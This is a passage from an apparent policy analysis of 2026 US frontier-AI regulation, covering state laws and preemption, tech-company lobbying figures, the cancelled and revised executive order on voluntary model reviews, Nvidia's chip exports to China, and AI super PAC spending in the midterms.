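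There is little sign that members reason that way. More often, they have used the prospect of federal action as an argument against state laws. In August 2024, eight California members of Congress intervened against SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits, and Newsom vetoed it the next month. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face hack that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thought it was better to regulate at the federal level, although there was no federal law two years after the veto.

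On balance, the state laws seem to have added to the pressure for a federal law. In mid-2025, when no state had a frontier law in force, the main preemption proposal contained no federal safety rules. A year later, the leading House bill included audits and incident reports, with the same computing threshold as the state laws. Mythos and the summer's hacks may account for part of that change. But companies that wanted to preempt the state laws now also had to support a federal law that could plausibly replace them.

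State laws have made agreement harder because each new duty gives its supporters more to lose from preemption. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditor laws in September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Without waiting for those regulations, California published recommendations on 18 November for further AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers and emergency powers, to close what it called a federal oversight "gap" (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If the state legislature adopts them in 2027, developers will want a single national rule more than they do now, and California will ask for more before it accepts one.

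## What has lobbying changed?

Lobbying by technology executives probably delayed one federal measure on frontier models in 2026, and may have weakened it. On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI testing, reportedly after hearing from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order he signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days to examine a new model, down from 90 in the earlier version. But both versions were voluntary, so neither would have created a duty to report. The effect of lobbying on the reporting bills in Congress is harder to determine, because a bill can fail without anyone having to explain why.

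### How AI companies lobby

Companies that employ lobbyists must register them with Congress and report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists for six companies in the second quarter of 2026 (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). The six are Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) put the figure for the first quarter at 307. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter, and 31 lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

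In the third quarter, OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and the Commerce and State Departments about security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, according to filings described in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying topics included export controls, AI provisions in a child-safety bill, and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity.

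Trade associations lobby for many companies, so a member can oppose a bill without doing so under its own name. TechNet, which opposed California's SB 53, spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter, and NetChoice spent $60,000.

Companies and their associations also submit written comments when an agency proposes a rule, as CCIA did on the Biden administration's plan for quarterly reports. Comments are the easiest kind of lobbying to check, because anyone can read them and compare the proposed rule with the final one. The quarterly reporting plan never became a final rule, so CCIA's comments can't be checked this way.

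A few executives can also talk to the president directly. Zuckerberg, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. The group says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July.

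### What the companies spent

The table shows spending on federal lobbying in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 7.1 | nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | about 14.9 | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 | usually above 3 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | about 3 | usually at least 2 |
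| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |

Most of the annual figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The approximate 2024 figures follow from the percentage changes it gives. Anthropic's 2025 total is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and its 2024 total is from PowerMap (2026), a less reliable website.

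The first-quarter figures for 2026 are Issue One's, as reproduced by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, and the second-quarter figures come directly from Issue One. For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and those for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic come from Infobae. The third-quarter entries for Google and Microsoft are only their usual spending levels, which come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

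The ranking is more reliable than the exact sums. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the third-quarter total for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million, although the three companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those methods make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the companies' combined figures.

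By any of these counts, the AI developers are spending much more on lobbying than they did. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.7 million and OpenAI about $3.7 million, each more than in all of 2025. Meta still spent more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined. These sums are small for companies of this size, and OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying cost as much as about three days of its search through old agent runs.

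The filings leave out some of the most effective kinds of lobbying. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't normally have to register, so a chief executive can phone the president without the call appearing in any filing. Written comments on a proposed rule don't count as lobbying contacts. The filings also omit advertising aimed at the public and the money that companies and their executives give to super PACs, which spend it on elections.

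The figures don't isolate AI either, because companies list the subjects they lobby on without dividing the money among them. Some of Meta's spending went on the Kids Online Safety Act, and Nvidia's third-quarter subjects included 6G networks and quantum computing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the closest thing to an AI-only figure, reporting that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that they received more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier. But this work also covers data centres and copyright, and many of the clients don't develop frontier models.

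### Does all the money oppose regulation?

The AI industry can outspend its critics. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Groups concerned with AI governance and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year, according to the news site Truthout, while a large defence technology company may spend millions.

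But the companies don't all want the same thing, as POGO notes. Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in every quarter of 2026, and in June it asked for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases. Filings also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls in the third quarter, although Anthropic has publicly supported strict limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia has campaigned against them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense doesn't show that a company got what it asked for.

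Companies lobby for government support as well as against rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The same article lists federal rules on releasing new models among the main subjects of the lobbying, after the government shut down Fable 5.

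### The signing that Trump cancelled

The order planned for 21 May was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the text. The Washington Times (2026) reported that under the draft, which Politico published, a developer could voluntarily show the government a powerful model up to 90 days before releasing it even to trusted partners. Secret tests of hacking ability would determine which models the scheme covered, as in the signed order. The Treasury would lead a voluntary body to find and fix software flaws.

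The draft order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. By 20 May, the White House had invited the heads of the largest technology companies to the ceremony.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March. Officials briefed him on the draft, and he indicated that he could accept it. Late on 20 May he began to object that the voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that a future administration might abuse it, The Decoder reports, citing the Washington Post. He called Trump the next morning. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, also spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Trump cancelled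 the signing a few hours before it was due, with some executives already on their way to Washington.

These three men did not speak for the whole industry or for all of Trump's supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. That same week, more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before their release, which went further than the draft.

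### Who said what about the cancellation

Trump is the only person directly involved who has explained on the record why the order was postponed, and most other accounts come from unnamed sources. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters. He said that the United States was leading China, that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, and that the order "could have been a blocker".

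| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Trump disliked parts of the order and feared it would harm the lead over China | Trump, to reporters |
| Trump "just hates regulation", and Sacks also "hated" the order | An unnamed source, to Axios |
| Sacks called Trump without telling anyone, including his own staff | An unnamed senior White House official, to Politico |
| Musk and others succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials, including some in the vice president's office and the National Economic Council | Unnamed people, to Semafor |
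| OpenAI supported the order | An unnamed person, to Semafor |

Several outlets agree that the three men spoke to Trump, so there is little doubt that the calls took place. It is less certain that the calls changed his mind. Trump's stated reason matches Sacks's views on regulation and China, but Trump had been promising to remove obstacles to AI since his 2024 campaign and could have reached the same view without the calls. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios's questions.

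The account of how the objections reached Trump is also odd, because Musk reportedly found allies in the National Economic Council, whose head, Kevin Hassett, had suggested a week earlier that the government would license AI models much as it approves drugs. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Hassett's remark gives some support to Sacks's worry, since at least one senior official was already thinking about turning tests into a licence.

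The draft had other problems. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Someone in the technology industry told Axios it was unclear why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, or whether a developer could still let allied governments test its model during the 90 days. A government official suggested another reason for the collapse: "It could be CEOs, or egos in general." Any of these disputes might have delayed the order even without the calls, but they were weeks old and the White House had still scheduled the ceremony.

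### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The best evidence that lobbying changed its contents is the review period, which was cut from 90 days to 30. Some companies had asked for 14 days, according to a Politico report relayed by The Decoder. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, interprets the cut as a response to apparent concerns in the White House and the industry. That reading is reasonable, though no public document shows who proposed 30 days.

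Much of the rest remained, including the secret tests, the clause ruling out mandatory licensing and the Treasury's role in coordinating software repairs. Sacks's main reported objection was that voluntary reviews could become mandatory in practice, and shortening the review does little to prevent that.

The cut still mattered to both developers and officials. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, so a full 90-day review would have lasted about as long as the gap between the two versions. Officials lost up to two months in which to find dangerous abilities and prepare for them. But developers can decline to take part, and the government would have learned nothing from a 90-day review if none of them had joined. More of them may accept a shorter one.

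The order was already voluntary before Sacks called, so lobbying can't be credited with keeping it voluntary. If Trump had signed the May draft, developers would still have had no legal duty to report test results or incidents, or to restrict access to their models.

If Trump "just hates regulation", the callers also deserve less credit, since he would have needed little persuading. But his dislike doesn't explain why he stopped when he was about to host a signing ceremony on Thursday morning, or why he signed a similar order 12 days later. It seems most likely that the calls gave him a reason to stop, and that the shorter review made it easier for him to sign the later order.

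The callers' success was also brief. Sacks had feared that voluntary reviews would slow releases, but by the end of June, even without those reviews, officials had forced Fable 5 offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

### Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China

The Commerce Department already required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump and spent months lobbying for permission to sell China the H200, one of the company's powerful chips. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues.

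This is stronger evidence of influence than the cancelled signing, because Nvidia's aim was public, its campaign was long, and the policy moved in the direction it wanted. Records released by the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The administration may have had its own reasons to allow the sales, but Nvidia could still have influenced the decision.

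Lobbying spending would not have predicted this result. Nvidia's spending grew almost eightfold in 2025, to $4.95 million, but Meta spent more than five times as much. In July, Axios (2025) reported that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Huang's access to Trump probably mattered more than the number of lobbyists.

Huang won the president's approval for the exports, but none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In November, after a scandal involving Huang drew attention to the exports, members of both parties pushed to add new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported including some restrictions, so Congress could reverse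 the president's approval.

Successful lobbying against a reporting law is harder to detect than Nvidia's lobbying, which led the government to issue licences that anyone can count. A company that opposes a reporting law needs Congress only to do nothing. If a committee chair drops a bill after a lobbyist's visit, the public cannot tell whether the lobbyist persuaded the chair or the chair was busy.

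### What would show influence

A change to a text is good evidence of lobbying's influence if someone can also show who asked for it. The cut from 90 days to 30 is such a change, but it doesn't show who asked for it. In Congress, the one clear change to a reporting deadline was the opposite of what a company trying to weaken the rules would want. The FRONTIER Act cut the 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. Lobbying may have softened other parts of the bill, but it didn't prevent this much stricter deadline in a summer when OpenAI and Anthropic spent record amounts on lobbying.

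The signing was postponed by 12 days, just after the calls. No similar sequence is public for the reporting bills, so any effect of lobbying on them is harder to see.

The most direct evidence would be a named decision-maker admitting that a company changed their mind. Trump has given his reasons for the postponement without crediting Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg. Emails or drafts from 21 May to 2 June could show who asked for 30 days and who agreed. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and, according to Lau and colleagues, have promised to investigate the White House's ties to the industry. They will be able to subpoena the emails and drafts, though the White House could try to withhold them.

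## Did election spending deter lawmakers?

The AI industry's election spending did not stop members of Congress from proposing rules for frontier models in 2026, though it may have discouraged others who never said so. On 23 June, Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost a primary for a seat in Congress after a group funded by AI investors spent more than $8 million against him. Within a month, House members had introduced two bills that would make developers report incidents. Groups that want stricter rules spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as the industry's group spent opposing him, so other lawmakers could interpret his defeat in different ways.

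### The two networks

Most of this money passed through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The best-known AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants a light national framework that overrides state laws and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which owns a stake in OpenAI, gave it $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

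The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, advertises for a national AI law and doesn't have to name its donors. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. But the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, wrote in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI.

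Public First, which started a few months later, supports stricter rules and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Anthropic gave Public First Action, the group's nonprofit arm, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC.

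Anthropic's $40 million donation to a nonprofit for public education "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", according to the company's statement in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), although many news outlets assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements. The donation may still have supported election spending indirectly. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that tax rules generally prevent this kind of nonprofit from spending half or more of its money on elections, so Anthropic's $40 million left room for the nonprofit to spend almost as much of other donors' money on them.

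Both networks supported candidates from both parties. By June, the three candidates who had received the most help from Leading the Future were Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois and Ritchie Torres in New York, who received about $1 million to $1.4 million each, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported that Public First's first advertisements supported two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. Public First later gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53.

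Meta ran a separate operation aimed at state politics. It planned to put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). That money could influence state AI laws, but it was not aimed at the members of Congress who would vote on a federal law.

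### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for the same networks vary widely because some count promises, some cash and others spending. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit, HR NEWS, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

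| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Money committed to Leading the Future, by its own announcement | NDTV Profit |
| $125 million | What Leading the Future says it raised in the second half of 2025 | HR NEWS |
| $50.3 million | What its main committee reported raising directly | HR NEWS |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
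| $80 million | What Public First Action had raised by September | Scripps News |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate seats | Stan |

The $140 million probably included a second $25 million from the Brockmans that never arrived. The two networks spent at least $117 million in total, well above the $79 million for House and Senate seats. Part of the difference went to state races, including more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida.

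Public First's count probably also includes issue advertising by its nonprofit. Excluding Anthropic's restricted gifts, Public First Action had raised only about $40 million by September, so the network would have needed other large donors to spend $63 million on elections alone. The $79 million figure, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, better measures the money aimed at Congress.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

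The winner of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan, was almost certain to go to Congress. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, wanted a federal law with mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models. Micah Lasher beat him 39% to 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, which also gives most of the sums below.

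| Who spent | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people in the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
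| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Employees of AI companies also gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000 directly. Sledge puts the two main networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million. The often-quoted total of $27 million also includes spending by smaller groups that supported Bores. Neither total includes Bloomberg's $10 million. With that added, each side spent about $18 million to $19 million.

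It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. Lasher was the favourite from the start and had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, but by May every poll put the gap at four points or less, and some showed him ahead.

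Bores therefore became more competitive while Leading the Future was attacking him. The attacks helped attract money to his side and may have raised his profile, but they may also have cost him votes. Nobody can separate these effects from those of the late wave of advertising in his favour, and the race had other well-known candidates, including John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg, who took 10.8% of the vote according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time*.

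The vote was not a choice for or against AI rules either. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company co-founded by Lonsdale, one of the network's donors. Lasher, who defeated Bores, was not an obvious ally for the network. He also favoured restrictions on AI, including a national moratorium on building data centres, and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't be "taking my cues" from either of the big AI companies interested in the seat.

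### How one defeat could warn others

Most House seats are safe for one party, so many members have more to fear from a primary than a general election. Few people vote in primaries, and several million dollars buys a lot of advertising in a single district. A member deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill might expect a little good publicity and a small chance of an attack that could end their career. Such attacks can deter members even if they usually fail, because a member can avoid the risk by leaving the bill to someone else.

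The crypto industry had already tried to deter lawmakers through election spending. In 2024, its super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticized the industry, and he lost. Candidates elsewhere could see that they might lose their own races if they opposed the industry. In Transformer's view, Leading the Future was trying the same strategy with Bores, the only candidate it had opposed by then. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

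The Bores race was a weaker warning to lawmakers than Brown's earlier race. Bores's opposition to the industry attracted $8 million in attacks but $19 million in support. Brown also won a Senate seat again in November 2026, partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Supporters of regulation can also threaten lawmakers with election spending. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June to oppose groups like Leading the Future, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Gomez lost his seat. Neither his defeat nor Bores's proves that the money decided the race, but an incumbent who had to choose a side might notice both.

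### What the midterms showed

Leading the Future's candidates for Congress won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 (59%). The difference mostly reflects which candidates each network picked. Leading the Future spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats.

Leading the Future's candidates could have won 41 of 48 races even if its money had no effect. As a hypothetical example, if 40 of the candidates each had a 97% chance of winning before anyone spent money on them, and the other eight each had an even chance, about 43 would be expected to win without any help.

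By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, after spending $27.38 million in the primaries. UA.News reports that the network thought spending in primaries did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

The two networks had spent $52.6 million on safe seats by late September, including on the fight over Bores, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. A seat that is safe for a party can still have a close primary, where spending can change who goes to Congress. Spending on a candidate who is already certain to win mainly buys goodwill.

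Another reason to distrust win rates is that they ignore how much was spent on each race, so a cheap advertisement for a popular incumbent counts as much as an expensive defeat. *Election results*, from White's tracker, reports that crypto and AI super PACs achieved their aim in 80 (91%) of the 88 seats where they had spent money on primaries, but that only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side.

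The industry's candidates did badly in competitive races. American Mission and a related super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. But the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Think Big had helped in his Florida primary, held a contested seat.

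The losses don't show that industry money harmed these candidates, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Stan notes that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including some whom Public First had supported for wanting stricter rules.

### What voters said about AI

Polls showed widespread worry about AI, but pollsters asked about different things. The figures come from the February Los Angeles Times article, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), NDTV Profit and the Daily Caller News Foundation.

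| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, reported in February | Whether the government will go far enough in regulating AI | 58% worried that it won't |
| AP-NORC, September | The pace of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds said more harm |
| Other exit polling, November | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% said "crucial" or "a major factor" |

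The last result matters most for deterrence, since politicians can often ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote. Days before the election, HR NEWS wrote that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The exit polling suggests that AI had become more important, but the two findings are compatible, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about prices or health care. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone afraid of rogue agents.

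None of these questions covered reporting rules or restricted access to models. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want incident reports, a ban on new data centres, or a complete halt. Still, the results make it hard for a member to argue that voters would punish support for AI safeguards. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would now fear voters much more than "pro-AI spending".

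### The donors who stepped back

Some of Leading the Future's donors backed away before any lawmaker publicly gave in. The network had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). The second half did not arrive. In a message to OpenAI staff in June, Brockman wrote that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The New York Times made the message public on 30 September.

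*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) credits pressure from OpenAI's staff for the withdrawal. NDTV Profit describes it as following staff anger "after the Bores race", but Brockman sent the message before Bores lost on 23 June, ten days after OpenAI published a post on 1 June distancing itself from the super PAC. The attacks on Bores may have influenced Brockman, but the result could not have. The payment was also already late by the end of March, before the tense meeting in May at which employees questioned OpenAI's policy chief about the super PAC. Staff pressure therefore explains the message well, but it explains the missing payment less completely.

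Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, so it had money to attack more candidates and chose not to. The lost $25 million did not force it to cut its campaign short.

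### What lawmakers did after June

Bores's defeat does not seem to have deterred members of Congress from publicly supporting AI rules. Nathaniel Moran introduced his incident-reporting bill two days after the primary, the FRONTIER Act followed in July with six sponsors, and 107 House Democrats asked in September for a vote on AI safeguards.

Leading the Future could not rely on the candidates it had helped, either. Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats the network helped most, called for "federal guardrails" to ensure AI develops carefully and transparently. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stayed closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

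After the election, members of Congress circulated several more bills and drafts, some bipartisan. According to AP, the leading ideas include mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, and some Republicans have backed proposals to slow AI development.

This is good evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but it can't rule out a weaker one. Members who sponsor AI bills are the least likely to have been deterred, and those who decided against sponsoring one left no record. The Hugging Face hack in July also gave lawmakers a new reason to act just as the New York primary might have deterred them, so even more of them might have sponsored bills without the primary.

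FRONTIER was also a fairly safe bill to sponsor, because it would preempt some state laws, and preemption is one of Leading the Future's main aims. A better test of deterrence is whether members will support strict federal rules that don't preempt state laws. Lori Trahan's planned rewrite of FRONTIER would keep the stronger state laws in place, but she outlined it after the midterms, when voters had just shown that they disliked the industry.

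The network may gain more from lawmakers' gratitude than from their fear. It helped many candidates who were going to win anyway, and some of them may now listen to it when it wants a bill delayed or weakened. Both sides have also courted the Democrats who are writing their party's AI policy. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, through a close primary in North Carolina.

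The threat of a primary challenge was also weakest in the months after Bores lost, because most states had already held their primaries. A member who sponsored a bill in July would usually not face another primary until 2028. Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 election, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose industry-backed candidates.

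## Do the arguments from growth and competition with China hold?

The economic arguments are much stronger against delaying or restricting a model's release than against requiring developers to report. Some estimates attribute perhaps a third of recent American growth to AI investment, and others much less, but there is little sign that reporting rules would reduce that investment. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, reporting would probably cost less than 1% of revenue. A 90-day wait before each release could cost several times as much, and would last about three-quarters as long as the best closed models' average lead over open ones.

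### The case against mandates

The Trump administration treats AI development as a race. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House argued that companies had to be free of red tape and that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether by the states or by Washington. David Sacks presented the plan as a roadmap for winning the race, according to News From The States.

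Senator Ted Cruz has credited the light regulation of the early internet with helping the American economy pull ahead of Europe's, and in September 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies.

Together these arguments make a serious case. AI companies are paying for a construction boom and supporting the share prices on which many households' savings depend. Their technical lead over China may be only a few months, so a review lasting weeks would lose them a significant part of it. A form takes as long to fill in at a firm with 50 employees as at one with 50,000, so reporting burdens small firms more, and the burden may be worse for open models. Since nobody yet knows which measurements best predict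 danger, Congress might write the wrong one into law and take years to correct it.

The Action Plan asked CAISI to evaluate models for national security risks in partnership with developers, so it did not object to officials learning about them. It opposed compulsion, so the question is how much compulsion would add to the cost.

### How much growth comes from AI?

*Our Rate-Hike Economy* (Richter, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and that business investment grew at 16.1%. The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists must infer its share. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and their parts.

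The GDP calculation subtracts imports because GDP measures production inside the country. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis explained this to ColoradoBiz with the example of a sofa that a shop buys from China for $500 and sells for $1,000. American GDP mostly records the $500 difference. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by $25 million.

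Subtracting imports only cancels spending that the investment figure has already counted, so it does not mean that imported servers shrink the economy. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) made this mistake. It reported that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth and concluded that AI investment was holding growth back. Without the data centres, the imports would have disappeared, but so would a larger amount of investment.

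Economists differ widely on the net effect. The Federal Reserve staff's figures in the table come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The others come from Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), written for the bank ING, and Harvard economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
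|---|---|---|---|
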